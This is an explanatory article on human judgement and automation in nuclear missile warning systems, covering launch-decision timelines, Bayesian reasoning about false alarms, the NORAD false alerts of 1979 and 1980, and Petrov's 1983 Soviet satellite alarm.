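# Human Judgement and Automation in High-Consequence Warning Systems: Lessons from Nuclear Safety

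## How a warning system turns signals into decisions

A warning system is a set of sensors, computers, procedures and people that monitors for a dangerous event and alerts whoever can respond to it. A household smoke detector is a small example. Nuclear-armed states and the operators of nuclear power stations run very large ones to detect extremely rare but catastrophic events, such as a missile attack or a reactor losing its coolant. These systems can fail by raising a false alarm, which warns of an event that is not happening, or by giving no warning of a real event, which is called a miss. Computers have done part of the work since the late 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE connected the centres that controlled interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. People still decide what an alarm means and how to respond.

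Missile warning shows the whole path from signal to decision. One difficulty, as with other warnings of rare disasters, is that nobody has experienced the event itself. No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false.

In the United States, missile warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn the nuclear forces and carry orders to them. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the system. They describe an "always/never" requirement, under which the forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and must never launch without one or by accident. A false alarm could lead to a catastrophic mistake without violating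 this requirement, because a president who believed the alarm could order a fully authorised launch.

### From the sensor to the command post

A ballistic missile is easiest to detect during the few minutes its engines burn, because the exhaust is bright in the infrared and satellites in high orbit pick it up. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain later track the missile itself as it coasts through space.

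US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces, set out the next steps in a 2011 instruction. The instruction was later released in part, and *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines it. Detection means picking an event out of a background of auroras, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction to work out whether the event threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the who, what, when and where to the command centres.

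*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, describes how the warning system of the time handled a satellite signal. The satellite relayed the signal to a ground station, where a computer interpreted it, passed an analysis to an operator and generated a message to the command posts. The command posts then checked that the site had sent the message. At NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, one team called the sensor sites, another compared the detected object with a catalogue of objects already in orbit, a third looked for solar activity and a fourth contributed intelligence, including notice of scheduled missile tests. NORAD's commander weighed all this and stated a level of confidence that the threat was real.

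Warning displays can mislead even when every part of the system works. Satellites and radars observe a launch from different positions, so one missile may appear as two. Four or five missiles surrounded by debris sometimes look like thirty.

Officers settled doubtful cases by conference call. In Marsh's account, a missile display conference joined the duty officers of four command posts. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. The next level, a missile attack conference, brought in the president. Her yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 add up to 17,796 routine conferences, 999 to evaluate possible threats, six threat assessment conferences (all over false alarms) and no missile attack conferences, so nearly all the sorting happened far below the president. The number of missiles detected has grown since then. Hayes reports six to 20 in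 a quiet shift at the Colorado base that handles the satellite data, and hundreds in a day during recent wars.

### Thirty minutes

A Russian intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) worked out what must happen in that time for American missiles to leave their silos before the warheads arrive.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
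|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume and transmits the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
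| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | American missiles leave their silos |
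| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president gets about seven minutes to decide. The briefing on how to retaliate comes at or before the moment when radars can first confirm an attack. Senior advisers take part only if they join the call in time, which Blair notes they sometimes fail to do in exercises and real events, and they speak only if the president asks for their views.

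Marsh estimated that the president would have more time, between 13.5 and 20.5 minutes, because she allowed only about a minute for each conference and three to six minutes for carrying out the launch. But by her figures, a missile from a submarine near the coast would land in roughly 9 to 12 minutes. That would leave the president two and a half minutes at best, and at worst the radar confirmation would arrive too late to leave any time to decide.

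### Launch on warning

The purpose of this haste is to allow launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has landed. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, traces the option to the first missile-warning radars, which gave about 15 minutes' notice. It also says satellites made the option more practical in the early 1970s. Launch on warning entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to a later collection (National Security Archive, 2019).

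Sources define the key terms differently. Marsh reserved "launch on warning" for acting on a low-confidence warning and used "launch under attack" for a launch after two types of sensor had both indicated an attack. NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) uses "launch under attack" for any launch of land-based missiles between the enemy's launch and the first impact. Both definitions of "launch under attack" describe launch on warning in the broad sense, since the only evidence of an attack is sensor data.

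A country can also wait until it has been hit before launching its own missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that Soviet planners considered launch on warning and rejected it. An alarm would have led to a conference call among the leaders, who could issue a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would normally have waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory before giving that order. The planners accepted that this would mean heavy losses. In one document, they assumed that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" of a missile launch, though Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little. A witness told the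 U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026 that China appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

Congress asked for a study of whether American presidents should have more time to decide on using nuclear weapons. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) conceded that a short deadline raises the risk of miscalculation, but recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly. They argued that this ability makes an attack less likely by complicating an attacker's plans, and that a president can always decline to use it. They preferred to reduce the time pressure through better-prepared advisers, and through forces and communications that could survive a first strike. Critics reply that a president may act on a false warning. The seriousness of that risk depends on how often alarms occur and how strongly an alarm indicates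 a real attack.

### The detection threshold

A sensor measures a quantity, such as the infrared brightness of a point, and the system reports an event when the measurement passes a set level, called the detection threshold. Some reflections are brighter than faint missiles, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Lowering the threshold detects more missiles but also reports more reflections.

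Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the strengths of real and spurious signals follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the alarm threshold until the sensor detects 99.9% of attacks would cut misses tenfold but also raise false alarms tenfold, to one day in 100. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas a better sensor can reduce both.

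STRATCOM acknowledges in its instruction that the relationship is adjustable and that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". In the same document, it repeatedly insists that warning must be "unambiguous", an expectation that Hayes considers misleading and perhaps delusional.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, American commanders adopted a policy of "assured" warning. They put speed first and accepted more false reports, because troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose little. A false report of an attack on North America could start a nuclear war, so the standards for reporting one are far stricter.

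Changes in sensitivity also make raw counts of alerts hard to interpret. The number of conferences NORAD called to evaluate possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. If he was right, the rise was not evidence that the system was getting worse.

### What an alarm proves

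How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on the base rate: how often the event occurs at all, before anyone considers a warning. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the calculation. Let p be the probability of an attack on a given day, d the probability that the sensor detects a real attack, and f the probability of a false alarm on a day without one. Then:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

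If p is 1 in 100,000, d is 99% and f is 1 in 1,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance of attack (0.0098). Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, we would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. Although the sensor almost never misses an attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because attacks are so rare. With the lower threshold described above, which catches 99.9% of attacks, an alarm would mean only about a 0.1% chance of attack.

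These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the daily probability of a nuclear attack, and RAND, an American research institute, found that the United States appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The false-alarm rate is plausible for the warning system as a whole, since there were six false threat assessments in seven years, or about one every 14 months.

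### Two kinds of sensor

Because a single alarm can be wrong, American practice requires two types of sensor, working on different physical principles, to confirm an attack warning. This rule is called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect echoes from solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume in satellite data, but it does not produce the radar track of an incoming warhead.

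The benefit is easiest to calculate in odds. With the illustrative figures, an alarm is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990. The first alarm raises the odds from 1:99,999 to about 1:101, and the second raises them to almost 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

Marsh also reached a reassuring result, using a different method. Assuming one false alarm a year, she estimated that it would take at least 19,467 years for two to overlap long enough to permit a mistaken launch in response to an apparent attack by land-based missiles. Under a policy of acting on one unconfirmed alarm, the lower bound was one year, on the pessimistic assumption that the alarm lasted long enough to convince the president.

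Both calculations assume that the two sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards, makes a double alarm less reliable. If one in 100 of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared fault that triggered both, a double alarm would mean about a 47% chance of attack instead of 91%. If the share were one in ten, the chance would be about 9%. Shared faults are a practical concern because data from different sensors eventually passes through the same computers and onto the same screens. The false warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 began in those computers. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers ended them by going back to the raw satellite and radar data. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, is concerned that China's interest in combining data from different sensors, and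 optimism there that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, may undermine the practice of separate confirmation.

### The same alarm in a crisis

The base rate changes with events. Suppose that during a severe crisis the probability of attack on a given day is 1 in 100. A single alarm from the same sensor now means a 91% chance of attack, the same as two independent alarms in peacetime, even though a patch of sunlight would set the sensor off just as easily as before. A false alarm is therefore most persuasive when tension is highest, which is also when leaders are most ready to act on it.

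*Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough for high confidence. NORAD also came to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it, even if the sensor had simply broken.

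It is reasonable to believe an alarm more in a crisis, but the result depends on the starting probability of attack, which is a human estimate that the alarm does not test. If the true probability that day were 1 in 10,000, the same alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that so little evidence exists for these probabilities that the figures may be "fuzzy", and that a prudent decision has to take this into account. The false-alarm rate may also change. If it rose tenfold in the confusion of a crisis, the 91% would drop to 50%.

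Waiting for the second sensor helps a great deal, because even a failure to detect missiles is evidence. If a satellite raises the alarm in the crisis and an independent radar that should detect the missiles finds nothing, the chance of attack falls from 91% to about 9%. If the radar also detects missiles, the chance rises above 99.9%. In Blair's timeline, the radar result arrives between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already discussing which targets to hit.

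Operators who warn American forces overseas must normally take two separate actions to release a missile report, so that nobody sends one by accident. Hayes found that a site commander may require only one action during a crisis or war.

### People and automated advice

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the usual terms for dividing work between people and machines. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a person stops it. One chain of command can contain both arrangements. Podvig thinks Soviet computers may have sent an alarm of a "massive launch" straight to the General Staff, with lower-level centres evaluating it afterwards, while a launch order still needed human approval.

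A person in the loop adds safety only by judging the machine's output well. One way to judge it badly is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, separate errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not alert them. They cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers because officials trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. In experiments, how often people over-rely on automated advice varies with the task.

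Base rates help to distinguish healthy doubt from algorithm aversion. An officer who distrusts a lone alarm in peacetime is reasoning correctly, since the chance of attack is about 1%. But after years of false alarms, that officer gets into the habit of disbelieving the screen, which becomes dangerous when a second, independent sensor also indicates an attack. Training and routinely tracing each false alarm to its cause can counteract this habit. Whether an organisation keeps up these practices depends on its safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention it gives to safety.

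## The false attack warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, computers at NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, reported Soviet missile attacks on the United States. The satellites and radars had detected no attack. Each time, the error arose in the equipment that processed their data or sent the results to other command posts. Congress investigated the alarms, and the government later declassified many of the memoranda that officials wrote about them. These records show almost minute by minute how officers decided that the warnings were false.

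*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained that four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and a new coastal radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent the results to the other posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two pictures of an attack from submarines, one direct and one from NORAD, but only NORAD's analysis of data from the big northern radars.

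### 9 November 1979

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave President Carter a detailed account of the first alarm within a fortnight. Odom (1979), military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. A simulated attack meant for testing had appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400.

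NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the display was convincing because it had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. It also appeared in several places at once, which made a local fault seem unlikely.

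Doubts arose within a minute. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon checked the data coming directly from the sensors and found no missiles. At about the same time, NORAD's staff saw that the satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. In less than six minutes the officers agreed that the warning was false.

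Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, as had the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote soon after the event and had access to the commands involved, so his account is the better evidence. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, and later writers may have mistakenly attributed that response to the November 1979 alarm.

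The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and complained to Carter that, according to reports, neither the president nor the defence secretary had known of it at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev's worry was reasonable. In a State Department (1979) memorandum, he wrote that such false alarms were not rare and that "a complacency" about handling them disturbed him.

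### A training tape or a software test

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. Forty years later, UPI (2019) still attributed the alarm to a missile launch drill.

The better-supported explanation is that a software test leaked into the live system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing NORAD's new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. In response, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, which fits this account. The tape story may have come from a real detail, since the State Department told NATO allies that the system had transmitted part of a test tape and that no operator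 had made an error.

Nobody established exactly how the test data reached the live displays. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. The cause matters for prevention because better training might stop a technician from picking up the wrong tape, but a leak between test software and live displays calls for separate computers. NORAD had already asked for a separate test system but had not received the money.

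### 3 and 6 June 1980

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed in the multiplexer, the device that assembled this message for transmission, and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending to the other command posts.

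The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and officers took no action. A much longer alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, according to the timings Brown gave Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and soon afterwards 200 |
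| Under 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles; the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
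| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC had telephoned NORAD at the start and learned that NORAD saw no missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were already convinced that the data was wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference. His purpose was to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions elsewhere. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's airborne command post had also taxied into position for take-off before the Pentagon told its crew to hold.

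NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June, the false missile warnings appeared again. Technicians had installed a program to intercept bad messages, but it did not stop these, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the officers concluded in a missile display conference that the warning was false, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

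The chip remains the accepted cause, and engineers working for the contractor Ford Aerospace concluded that it was responsible. But in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Why officers found the June alarms easier to doubt

People had written the November data to look like a Soviet attack, so it was consistent across missiles and command posts. In June the numbers came from a broken part. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the June numbers: the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense, and different command posts were shown different attacks.

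In a real attack, the satellites would have detected the missiles first, then the coastal radars and, several minutes later, the northern ones. On 3 June, the missile count displayed at SAC jumped from two to 200, disappeared, and then returned as 2,020. The Pentagon's screen was blank for the first 12 minutes and then indicated that 220 missiles had hit the country, though nothing had exploded.

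The June alarm lasted more than five times as long as the November one, even though officers recognised the data as false within minutes. They did not know where it was coming from, and more of it kept arriving. SAC alerted its bomber crews despite these doubts. Its instructions were to do so at any sign of attack, because bombers that waited for certainty might not escape the first warheads. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps away from sending it to its target.

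They worried more about the opposite error, missing a real attack. Officers had handled stray data well on an otherwise quiet night, but a real attack might come while they were still searching for the source of a false warning. Brown shared this concern and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored.

### How much a second screen can prove

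In November 1979, the displays at the different command posts agreed with one another, but this was almost no evidence of a real attack because they all showed the output of the same computer.

In the previous section's example, a second alarm raised the chance of attack from about 1% to 91% if it was independent, but only to about 9% if it repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms. More generally, suppose a second display would show a real attack 99% of the time, and let r be the probability that it repeats a false alarm from the first. Then:

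odds after both alarms = odds after the first alarm × (0.99 / r)

When r is 0.1, the odds rise only about tenfold. A display that exactly copies the first adds no evidence, because it agrees whether the alarm is true or false. The chance that the alarm is true stays at 1% however many copies there are.

Raw sensor data was useful because it reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through the faulty equipment. If an independent sensor would detect 99% of attacks and shows nothing, the odds of attack after one alarm fall about a hundredfold, from 1:101 to roughly 1:10,000. This holds only if the sensor is working, so it mattered in November that officers could see that the satellites and radars were operating normally. The protection was incomplete because the other posts depended on NORAD's computers for data from the northern radars, and could check a report of intercontinental missiles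 only against the satellites.

### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a member of Carter's National Security Council staff who later ran the CIA. Brzezinski told Gates that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour.

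The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June is more likely because the call came at night. The June alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m., whereas the political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), has the November alarm beginning at 8:50 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also contains only twos and zeros, like the numbers the failed chip produced in June. However, Gates wrote that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, which was the cause of the November alarm. Gates or Brzezinski probably confused the cause of the November alarm with that of the June one.

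A third incident may have added to the confusion. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom because a west coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski later that day that it was "chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer had decided not to bring Brzezinski into the call because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

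### How many alarms went this far

Radars had produced false attack warnings since they first came into service. In October 1960 the new radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack that officers soon recognised as false. Marsh's thesis contains the fullest published counts of false warnings for later years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
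|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater give the same figures for 1979 and list the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. Besides those in October, November and June, there was one in March 1980 over real missiles, which the Soviet Union had fired from near the Kuril Islands during troop training. The computers calculated that one missile might reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

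*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. This appears to be a mistake, because Odom noted that same day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the alarm had stayed below the level of such a conference. Brown's account agrees.

Marsh's figure for 1978 looks too low. On 21 June that year, a computer error at a radar site led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference, which Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, called the third of the year. Odom's count raises the total for 1977 to 1983 from Marsh's six to at least seven, or about one a year. Three months before the June conference, Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter that there had been only seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. Either the rate rose sharply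 that spring or Odom and Brzezinski were counting different things.

### The repairs

NORAD's most expensive repair, a $16 million off-site test facility in Colorado Springs, dealt with the November fault. The facility was a working equivalent of the 427M with no electrical connection to the live system. An incident in March 1980 had also shown the need for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that during a test of a radar not yet in service, the system matched a simulated target to a real one, and NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later. Officials approved the facility in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began work in September 1980.

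After the June alarms, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines and adopted an ordinary communications test message. It installed a display of everything it sent to the other posts, with an alarm that sounded whenever an outgoing message reported missiles. New software compared each message with the data used to produce it. The posts also kept a voice line open so that officers could immediately ask one another what they were seeing. SAC changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

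These changes dealt with the faults that had occurred, but the 427M itself remained. GAO blamed the 427M's wider problems on divided management and on a 1970 decision to make NORAD use standard military computers that were unsuited to its work. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and it was running five years late. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events had not stopped, and that the computers at NORAD and at other commands still did not process data identically.

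### Estimating the risk of war by false alarm

Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In July 1980 a White House aide proposed a study of the chances of accidental nuclear war. Odom argued against the study in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980), partly because it could start debates the administration could not win about weaknesses in command and control.

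In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler published a model of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, using public information. Its main inputs are how often serious false alarms occur, how often the two countries are in a crisis, and how likely leaders are to launch in response to an alarm. The model combines these using fault trees, which break an outcome down into the events that must happen for it to occur, and Poisson processes, which describe events that happen at random at a steady average rate. Its estimates of the probability of such a war range from a few in 10,000 to several in 100 per year.

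A simplified version shows why the range is so wide. If serious false alarms occur λ times a year on average, and each has a probability q of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−λq). The conference counts suggest λ is about 1. If q is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 0.1% a year, or 4% over 40 years. If q is 1 in 100, the risk is about 1% a year, or 33% over 40 years.

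We can learn very little from history about q, the chance that a false alarm ends in a launch. Even if q were 35%, there would be about a 5% chance of seven alarms in a row passing safely. The true figure for alarms like those at NORAD must be far lower, since officers dismissed them in minutes and never involved the president. The greater danger is an alarm that a second sensor also seems to confirm during a crisis. The published American counts contain no example of this, so we can't use them to estimate how a president would respond.

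The steady rate is also doubtful. The alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 all came from the same faulty device, so they were not three independent events. Moscow has published no comparable counts, so the Russian half of any such model has to rely on American figures or on judgement. A crisis can also cause false alarms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba. On 28 October its operators were running a test tape of a missile launch from the island when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported to NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida. NORAD learned that the report was false when there was no explosion at the predicted time of impact.

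## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket from Norway and set off another alarm, although Norway had announced the launch in advance.

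The public evidence on these alarms is much thinner than the evidence on the NORAD alarms. Podvig found almost no documents about Soviet nuclear incidents and had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The 1983 alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, described it in his memoirs. Most of the details come from Petrov. The American journalist David Hoffman interviewed him in 2006 for *The Dead Hand* (2009), which Podvig considers the best account.

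### How Oko looked for missiles

The satellite system, Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), was meant to gain time. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes before impact. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that satellites could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting the launch itself. The extra time was most useful to a leader willing to act before the radars had confirmed an attack.

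According to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), each satellite carried an infrared sensor and a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm wide. The sensor could pick out a burning rocket engine against black space, but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore observed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would appear above the edge of the planet, against space.

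To get this view, the satellites flew long, narrow orbits that took them from about 600 km to 39,700 km above the Earth twice a day. Each could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. The designers planned for nine so that several could watch the same area at once, which would make it less likely that sunlight, direct or reflected from clouds, would blind them all.

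Computers at Serpukhov-15, a closed military settlement south-west of Moscow, analysed the satellite data and determined whether it showed a launch. Operators could view images from the satellites, but only as a secondary check. Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), says the designers were particularly proud of leaving the assessment to computers.

Oko had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites had destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military formally accepted the system for service in December 1982, nine months before the false alarm.

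### The night of 26 September

Petrov was an engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's software. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019), he also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the control centre to keep up his knowledge of the system.

Petrov described the night in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, and then for a third, a fourth and a fifth. The warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the console displayed this rating as the figure 3.

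The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The observers told Petrov they had seen no missiles, but under the rules they were only a support service, and he was supposed to base his decision on the computer. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he had been right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

Ground radar could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack in time. It would have detected real missiles roughly 15 minutes after launch, and Russia Matters puts the time Petrov had to decide at 10 minutes. Some accounts, including Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), mention that the radars showed nothing. In the first minutes this was not evidence either way, because they would have shown nothing during a real attack too. From about the fifteenth minute, the lack of detections was strong evidence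 that the alarm was false.

### How sunlight imitated missiles

Forden and colleagues suggest that sunlight reflected off high clouds probably caused the false alarm, though they call this explanation a guess. When the alarm sounded, the satellite, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, and the air absorbs much of the infrared light on its long, slanting path to the satellite. But high clouds have less air above them to absorb the light, and near the equinox the sun could be at the right angle for them to reflect it straight at the satellite. In this explanation, the computer reported one launch after another as different clouds reflected the light.

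A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting. A reflection could still have caused the alarm, since the software should have rejected it. In 1984 the Soviet Union added a satellite that stayed above a fixed point in the Atlantic and gave a second view of the missile fields from a very different direction.

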